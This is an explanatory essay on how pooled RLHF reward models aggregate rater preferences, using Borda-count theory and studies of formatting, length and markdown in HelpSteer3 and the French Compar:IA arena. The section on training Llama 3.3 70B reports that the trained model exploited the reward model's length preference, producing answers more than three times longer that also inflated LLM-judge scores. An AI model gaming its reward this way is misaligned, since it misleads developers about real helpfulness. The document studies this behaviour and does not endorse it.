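Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement in MultiPref mostly to differences in what raters want. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) attributes it to differences in how reliable raters are, and estimates an average reliability of 0.646 for the same dataset, where 0.5 is no better than random. Under the second interpretation, a careful rater who often pictured an unusual user would get a low reliability score and have less influence on training. A distributional reward model would fit the votes equally well under either interpretation.

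The right remedy for disagreement depends on its cause. Saravanan and colleagues set out three options: averaging the votes if the disagreement is noise, personalising if raters differ persistently, and asking for more information or abstaining if many raters have no real preference. They prove that if two situations produce the same plain votes but need different remedies, any test based on those votes will choose wrongly at least half the time in one of them. A reward model trained on such votes has the same limit, even if it predicts them perfectly. MultiPref's ties help to identify raters with no preference, but nobody can separate lasting differences from noise without repeated judgements.

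Even repeated judgements from the same rater could lead to the wrong remedy, because a rater who always imagines that the user is a student seems to have a lasting personal preference. Personalising the model to that rater would still leave out what the user needs.

Predicting a separate spread of scores for each response also leaves out how each rater's scores for the two responses are related. Suppose the long and short antibiotics answers each receive a 5 from half the raters and a 1 from the other half. The raters who give the long answer a 5 might be the ones who give the short answer a 1, as would happen if half had pictured a student and half a parent on a phone. Or half the raters might be generous and give both answers a 5, while the rest are harsh and give both a 1. The predicted distributions would be identical, although every rater has a strong preference in the first case and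 no rater has any in the second.

The correlation term in the mean-variance model is never negative, so it can represent raters who like or dislike both answers together, but not raters who tend to like one and dislike the other. Even a model that captured these opposing preferences would give the student and the parent the same two distributions, because its input contains nothing about either person. To choose the long answer for one and the short answer for the other, it would need information about the user in its input, and training labels from raters who had that information too.

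## What one pooled reward does to formatting

A pooled reward gives each response a single score, so training has to rank a headed list above or below a plain paragraph even when raters disagree about which is better. Format contributed to between a fifth and a third of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined. Training in effect combines the raters' preferences using a voting rule, which the developers may not know they have chosen.

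### The voting rule inside a reward model

The rule is the Borda count, which ranks a response by how often it beats the others across all voters. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, it is

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \succ z \mid x)\big]$$

Here $P(y \succ z \mid x)$ is the share of votes that $y$ gets against a rival $z$, and the average runs over all the responses that raters compare. A response counts as tying with itself. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training gives one response a higher score than another exactly when its Borda count is higher. This holds for any kind of hidden context, including different imagined users, under three conditions:

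- Raters cast an unlimited number of votes, on pairs drawn at random.
- The mix of hidden contexts is the same for every pair.
- The reward model can give each response any score, whatever it gives the others.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the score of $y$ changes slightly, the training loss changes in proportion to the difference between the win rate that the model predicts for $y$ and the actual one. At the lowest possible loss, that difference is zero for every response, so

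$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] = B(y)$$

The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, because the rivals are the same. A response with a higher Borda count therefore has a higher score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry later found it independently. Zermelo, Bradley and Terry all assumed that the votes came from one shared set of scores. The ranking result doesn't need that assumption, so it still applies when half the raters picture a student and the other half picture a parent on a phone.

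### Small gains for most users, large losses for the rest

With only two responses, the Borda count is majority rule, which ignores how much each voter cares. Suppose 60% of the people who ask about antibiotics gain 1 unit of benefit from a headed list over a paragraph, and the other 40% lose 5. The list changes the average benefit by

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 5 = -1.4$$

If each person votes for the format they prefer, the list gets 60% of the votes, and its pooled reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. The gap would be the same if the minority lost 50 instead of 5 from getting the list.

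Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem using the example of a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US award for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns in training to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need the grant.

The result of the formatting example depends on how consistently people vote. If they follow the Bradley-Terry formula instead of always choosing the format that suits them, those who gain 1 from the list choose it 73% of the time, and those who lose 5 almost never do. The list then gets only 44% of the votes, and the pooled reward correctly favors the paragraph. People who care little vote less consistently, so the vote shares roughly reflect how much people care.

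That measure is easily outweighed. The list wins again if the people who mildly prefer it choose it more than five times in six. If those people make up 70% of users, the list also wins, with 51% of these noisier votes, although it still lowers the average benefit by 0.8.

A better analysis of the votes cannot always fix this. Suppose half of users gain 3 units of benefit from the list and half lose 1, so the average rises by 1. If instead half gain 1 and half lose 3, the average falls by 1. If people vote for what suits them, the list gets half the votes in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from such comparisons. Fitting a model to numerical ratings would recover the averages, but only if people's ratings measure benefit on the same scale. The PRISM participants could not always repeat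 their own scores.

The pooled reward ranks responses by average benefit if the hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to every response. That is plausible for slips of attention but less plausible for formatting, where the same fact about a user, such as a small screen, can make one response worse and the other better.

### When there are more than two formats

A pooled reward can favor a format other than the one most people like. Siththaranjan and colleagues constructed a case with three options where this happens, and the options could just as well be formats. Sixty percent of users value a guide with many headings at 10, and the rest value it at 0. Ninety percent value a lightly formatted answer at 3. The other 10% value that answer at 1, and they all value the guide at 0. Everyone values a plain paragraph at 2.

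| Response | Average benefit | Votes against the guide | Votes against the light version | Votes against the paragraph | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headed guide | 6.0 | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| Light formatting | 2.8 | 40% | – | 90% | 0.60 |
| Plain paragraph | 2.0 | 40% | 10% | – | 0.33 |

The guide has the highest average benefit and beats both rivals, but the light version scores highest because it beats the paragraph so easily. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favoring broad acceptability over strong support, a tendency that critics of the Borda count say rewards blandness. Under the theorem, then, pooled rewards can push models towards heavier or lighter formatting, depending on the votes and on which responses raters compare.

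The ranking also depends on how often each response appears, because more frequent rivals count for more in the formula from *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025). In the table, each response appears equally often. If plain paragraphs made up less than a quarter of the responses, the guide would come first, even though nobody's preferences had changed. Language models tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the winning format can depend partly on how many plain-paragraph answers the model happened to write.

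Developers can also change the winner by combining votes before training. According to *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), the usual practice is to assume that raters share the same preferences and merge their votes by majority or by combining rankings. Halpern and colleagues point out that majority labels replace the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. The guide wins two contests, so it would now come first. In the earlier example with two formats, majority labels would turn a 60–40 vote into a unanimous one, and the gap between the formats' scores would keep growing until something else in training stopped it.

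Raters who understood the Borda count could exploit it. If everyone who loves the guide voted for the plain paragraph over the light version, against their real preference, the light version's Borda count would fall to 0.40 and the guide would win.

### How training enlarges a small gap

A score gap of 0.405 does not by itself change what a chatbot writes. That happens in the last step of RLHF, when developers train the language model to raise its reward. If this training worked perfectly, the chance of each response would be

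$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. For two formats, this means multiplying the starting odds of a list by the odds in the vote, raised to the power $1/\beta$. The vote odds are 1.5 for a 60–40 split. If the model starts with equal numbers of lists and paragraphs and $\beta$ is 1, it ends up writing lists 60% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and 98% of its answers are lists. (The same $\beta$ means different things for differently scaled rewards, so 0.1 is only an illustration.)

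The table compares these outcomes with a model that always writes paragraphs.

| How the format is chosen | Share of lists | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | −0.70 |
| Pooled reward, β = 1 | 60% | −0.84 |
| Pooled reward, β = 0.1 | 98% | −1.38 |
| The single format with the higher average benefit | 0% | 0 |
| The format each user prefers | 60% | +0.60 |

The second and last rows have the same share of lists, but with the pooled reward, the model gives lists to users at random, and many go to users who are worse off with them. A stronger penalty keeps the model from writing almost nothing but lists, but it can't match lists to the users who want them. Even a perfect voting rule would only achieve the result in the fourth row, because the result in the last row requires information about the user.

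### What a pooled reward can adapt to

A pooled reward can favor different formats for different prompts. It can score headings highly in a software installation guide and poorly in a wedding toast, and it can respond to a clue such as "I'm reading this on my phone". But two people who type the same words get answers from the same distribution, even if their needs differ.

Even clues in the prompt help only if the model picks them up. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives an example in which a model with limited capacity represents three different queries in the same way, losing context that the prompts contained. The Borda count then selects one option even though another has a higher total benefit, and that other option is never the best for any single query.

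A milder version of this problem affects any reward model that learns general rules. Suppose a model can detect only whether a response has headings. In 90% of comparisons, the prompt is a practical question and raters prefer headings 70% of the time. In the other 10%, the prompt asks for a letter of condolence and every rater prefers plain prose. Headings win 63% of all votes, so this model would favor them in condolence letters too. Real reward models detect much more than headings, but Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that a reward model whose scores depend on shared parameters can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every rater agrees.

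### Length and markdown in HelpSteer3-Preference

Preferred responses do tend to have more formatting. Wang and colleagues counted characters and markdown in HelpSteer3-Preference. Markdown is a set of symbols, such as asterisks and hash signs, that software can display as bold text and headings. Each cell gives the average for preferred responses, then for rejected ones.

| Subset | Characters | Headings | Bold passages | List items |
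|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,803 / 1,659 | 0.12 / 0.04 | 3.5 / 2.3 | 5.6 / 4.9 |
| Science and technology | 1,785 / 1,614 | 0.26 / 0.12 | 4.3 / 3.0 | 7.2 / 6.1 |
| Code | 2,285 / 1,914 | 0.29 / 0.13 | 2.8 / 1.7 | 5.8 / 4.4 |
| Multilingual | 1,130 / 1,091 | 0.33 / 0.09 | 3.0 / 1.7 | 6.2 / 5.8 |

Preferred responses in the general subset had nearly three times as many headings as rejected ones. But headings were rare, so the difference was about eight headings per hundred responses. The difference in bold text was larger, at more than one extra bold passage per response.

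These averages don't show that raters chose responses for their formatting. Seventeen models wrote the responses, and the better models may have used more bold text. The instructions could also have produced the pattern, since they built on the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, which favored better formatting.

Wang and colleagues suggest another reason. The annotation platform displayed markdown as real headings and bold text, which may have made formatted responses more appealing. Someone who reads the same response in a plain-text window sees stray asterisks. The user's display is part of the user context, but every rater may have had the same display. If so, it would cause no disagreement between raters, and a developer who looked only for split votes would miss its effect.

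### Formatting in the French arena

Compar:IA, a website run by the French government, lets visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,113 French-language votes on 116 models, leaving out ties. Like the team behind Chatbot Arena before them, they used style control, which adds differences in style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

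$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big)$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the two models' general strengths, $\Delta_f$ is the difference between their replies on a feature such as bold text, and $\gamma_f$ is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. Because general strength has its own terms, a model that wins often and uses a lot of bold text doesn't make bold text look more popular than it is.

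Replies with one standard deviation more bold text had 19% higher odds of winning, which would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 54% between two otherwise equal replies. After also adjusting for length, vocabulary and sentence structure, the increase in odds was 11%, or a 53% chance of winning. With the same adjustment, the increase for headings fell from 9% to 7%. For lists, it fell from about 7% to under 2% and was no longer statistically significant.

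The preference for bold text was widespread but uneven. Among the 14 subjects with enough votes, it ranged from 15% higher odds in education to 64% in politics and government, although the estimates for smaller subjects were uncertain. Results also varied by task, as this selection shows:

| Task | Bold text | Code blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | +38.9% | −1.5% |
| Summaries | +34.7% | −4.5% |
| Code | +28.1% | +13.1% |
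| Explanations | +26.7% | −1.0% |
| Writing | +15.1% | −6.1% |
| Translation | −11.8% | +23.2% |

The negative figure for bold text in translation could be due to chance. Zilinskas and colleagues also used unvalidated keyword rules to sort prompts into tasks, and about a third of the prompts fitted no category. Still, their code block results show that an average can mislead, because code blocks made no detectable difference across all votes but were associated with winning on coding prompts and losing on writing prompts.

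A pooled reward could learn most of these differences, because the subject and task are usually clear from the prompt. But the prompt doesn't distinguish between people who ask the same question. An 11% average could mean that almost everyone slightly prefers bold text, or that many people want it and nearly as many don't. The data have no user identifiers, so nobody can check whether the same voters keep choosing bold text.

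Style control doesn't solve this problem either. It uses one $\gamma_f$ for each feature, so a reward model that subtracted the formatting term would reduce the effect of bold text by the same amount for a student and for a parent on a phone. It is also unclear whether the adjusted rankings are better. With all the style features included, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. But adjusting for formatting alone slightly lowered the ranking's correlation with each of seven benchmarks of models' abilities, though none of the changes was statistically clear.

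### Two ways to hide the user

Visitors to Compar:IA judge replies to their own prompts, so their preference for bold text cannot come from mistaking who the user is. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were also the users, and they tended to favor headings. People evidently like some formatting in replies meant for them.

The reward model still lacks the user's context. Arena votes combine the preferences of real users in proportion to how often they visit the site, while outside raters' votes may combine the preferences of imagined users in proportion to how often raters picture them. The two mixes can differ greatly. Suppose 40% of the people who ask a question want a list, but 80% of raters picture someone who does. If raters make no other errors, they will choose the list 80% of the time, and the pooled reward will strongly favor it even though most real users don't want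 it.

If visitors to the arena resembled the chatbot's users, training on arena votes would give most users the format they want, which in this case is lists. The users who wanted paragraphs would still get lists. Better information for raters can bring the share of votes for each format closer to what users want, but only a reward model that receives user context can distinguish the two groups.

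### From preference labels to a model's answers

HelpSteer3-Preference also shows how much formatting can grow in training. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on its three English subsets and another on its multilingual subset. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B with each of them and, for comparison, with an older reward model. The table gives averages per answer on WildBench.

| Model | Characters | Headings | Bold passages | List items |
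|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3,790 | 0.6 | 5.7 | 11.0 |
| Trained with the English reward model | 13,133 | 9.7 | 25.3 | 29.0 |
| Trained with the multilingual reward model | 3,607 | 1.0 | 5.7 | 9.6 |
| Trained with the older reward model | 4,154 | 1.7 | 14.1 | 18.3 |

After training with the English reward model, answers were more than three times as long and had 16 times as many headings. In the reward model's own training data, preferred responses were less than 20% longer than rejected ones and averaged fewer than 0.3 headings. Wang and colleagues conclude that training exploited the reward model's preference for length, pushing answers well beyond the lengths in that data.

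Some of the extra formatting appeared because the model wrote more. Per thousand characters, list items fell from 2.9 to 2.2 and bold passages rose slightly, from 1.5 to 1.9, but headings rose nearly fivefold.

The multilingual results show that such changes are hard to predict from the number of headings in the labels. The multilingual subset had the largest relative difference in headings between preferred and rejected responses, yet the model trained on it averaged only one heading per answer. Its reward model was also much less influenced by length than the English one. On RM-Bench, which pairs correct responses with subtly wrong ones, both reward models chose the correct response about 85% of the time when both responses were short. When the wrong response was longer, accuracy fell to 60% for the English model and 78% for the multilingual one. Adding markdown to the longer response lowered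 these figures to 55% and 77%.

It isn't clear why the two differed, because the subsets had different languages, prompts, vendors and raters. When asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music as text, the trained English model supplied one along with an introduction to the notation, a list of software and tips for composing. Wang and colleagues guess that its answers were long because many raters in the general subset probably knew little about such niche subjects and may have preferred answers that would help a beginner.

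This hypothesis is also about user context, but it differs slightly from the imagined-user one. It proposes that raters judged answers by their own needs and the reward applied those needs to everyone, including musicians who only wanted the tune. Wang and colleagues did not test this, but they note that the usefulness of such a long answer depends on what the user already knows, and they suggest personalisation as future work.

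The longer answers also scored better on three benchmarks that use LLM judges. On Arena-Hard, the score rose from 62.4 to 87.0. A developer relying on these scores would have seen the change as an improvement, and it may have been one for some users.

### Do reward models exaggerate what raters like?

Testing whether people like formatting itself requires responses that differ in little else. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena, producing pairs in which only one answer was a list. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models trained on the Skywork preference collection scored the same pairs.

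The reward models preferred the list about as often as the human majority did, and their choices differed from the majority's on only about 15% of pairs. So training did not introduce the preference for lists, at least for short questions. For jargon and vague claims, the models' choices differed from people's more than half the time.

In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data, the structured response won 65.5% of the time when only one was structured. A response with jargon won 54.4% of the time against one without. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these labels as human preferences, but Wang and colleagues note that Skywork combines datasets labelled by people with others labelled by language models. Some of the preference for structured responses may come from the language models' labels.

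The jargon result is more suggestive about user context, because technical language helps experts and hinders beginners. One would expect a slim majority for jargon from a mixture of the two groups, but also if jargon often appeared in more accurate answers. Either way, the reward models favored jargon much more than people did when they compared the rewritten pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected response had one of these features. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists. A developer who trains away a preference for lists may be going against what the raters prefer, and the change again applies to every user.

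In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for such preferences without choosing the features beforehand. They trained a language model to describe, in plain words, what a reward model likes about the higher-scoring of two responses. They then tested each description by adding the feature to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the other. For RM-Mistral-7B, one of three reward models they studied, recurring preferences included dividing a process into ordered steps and padding an answer with extra explanation. They considered only the first a real improvement. Even with the best version of their method, descriptions for this reward model passed both tests only about 45% of the time, so individual descriptions are not very reliable.

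Ordered steps help a reader who is carrying out a procedure for the first time, but slow down one who only needs to know whether it is possible. He et al. explained the scores of reward models rather than the labels behind them, and did not vary the user.

### Explanations that need no missing user

The simplest alternative is that formatting helps almost everyone. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which signals such as headings and emphasis improved how well people remembered and applied teaching material. If bold text makes an answer easier to follow for both the student and the parent, a reward that favors it works as intended. But those studies tested learning, not choices between chatbot replies, and formatting could still hurt some readers even if it helps on average. The average gain is also little evidence about whether ten headings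 are better than one.

Length is another possible explanation, because longer answers tend to contain more bold text and lists. In the French arena, adjusting for length and language nearly halved the link with bold text on the same set of votes, from 20% to 11%. Some of that link could arise because longer answers are more complete. Completeness is harder to use as an explanation for the rewritten lists in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, because the two versions had roughly the same content.

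Raters may also rely on formatting because a neat answer looks careful and checking whether it is right takes longer. In the French arena, after adjusting for length and language, bold text was associated with 16% higher odds of winning when visitors voted after one message, but only 3% higher odds when they voted after several. Perhaps visible cues matter less once people have seen how a model handles a conversation. But visitors chose whether to continue, and those who did may have had different questions or read more carefully from the start.

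Raters may rely more on such shortcuts when they lack user context, as the drop in style-based reasons in the experiment by Malaviya and colleagues might suggest. None of the formatting studies discussed here both varied what raters knew about the user and measured formatting in a model trained on the resulting labels, so they cannot show how much of a model's formatting comes from missing context.

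Such an experiment would need real users whose needs are known, and one set of response pairs that differ mainly in format. Two groups of raters would judge the pairs on the user's behalf, but only one group would be told about the user. Researchers would then train a reward model on each group's labels, without giving either model the user's details, and use each to train a language model. If the uninformed raters' labels led to more headings, those raters' guesses about the user would be a likely cause. A third reward model, trained on the informed raters' labels with the user's details in its input, would show how much users lose when the reward model lacks those details.
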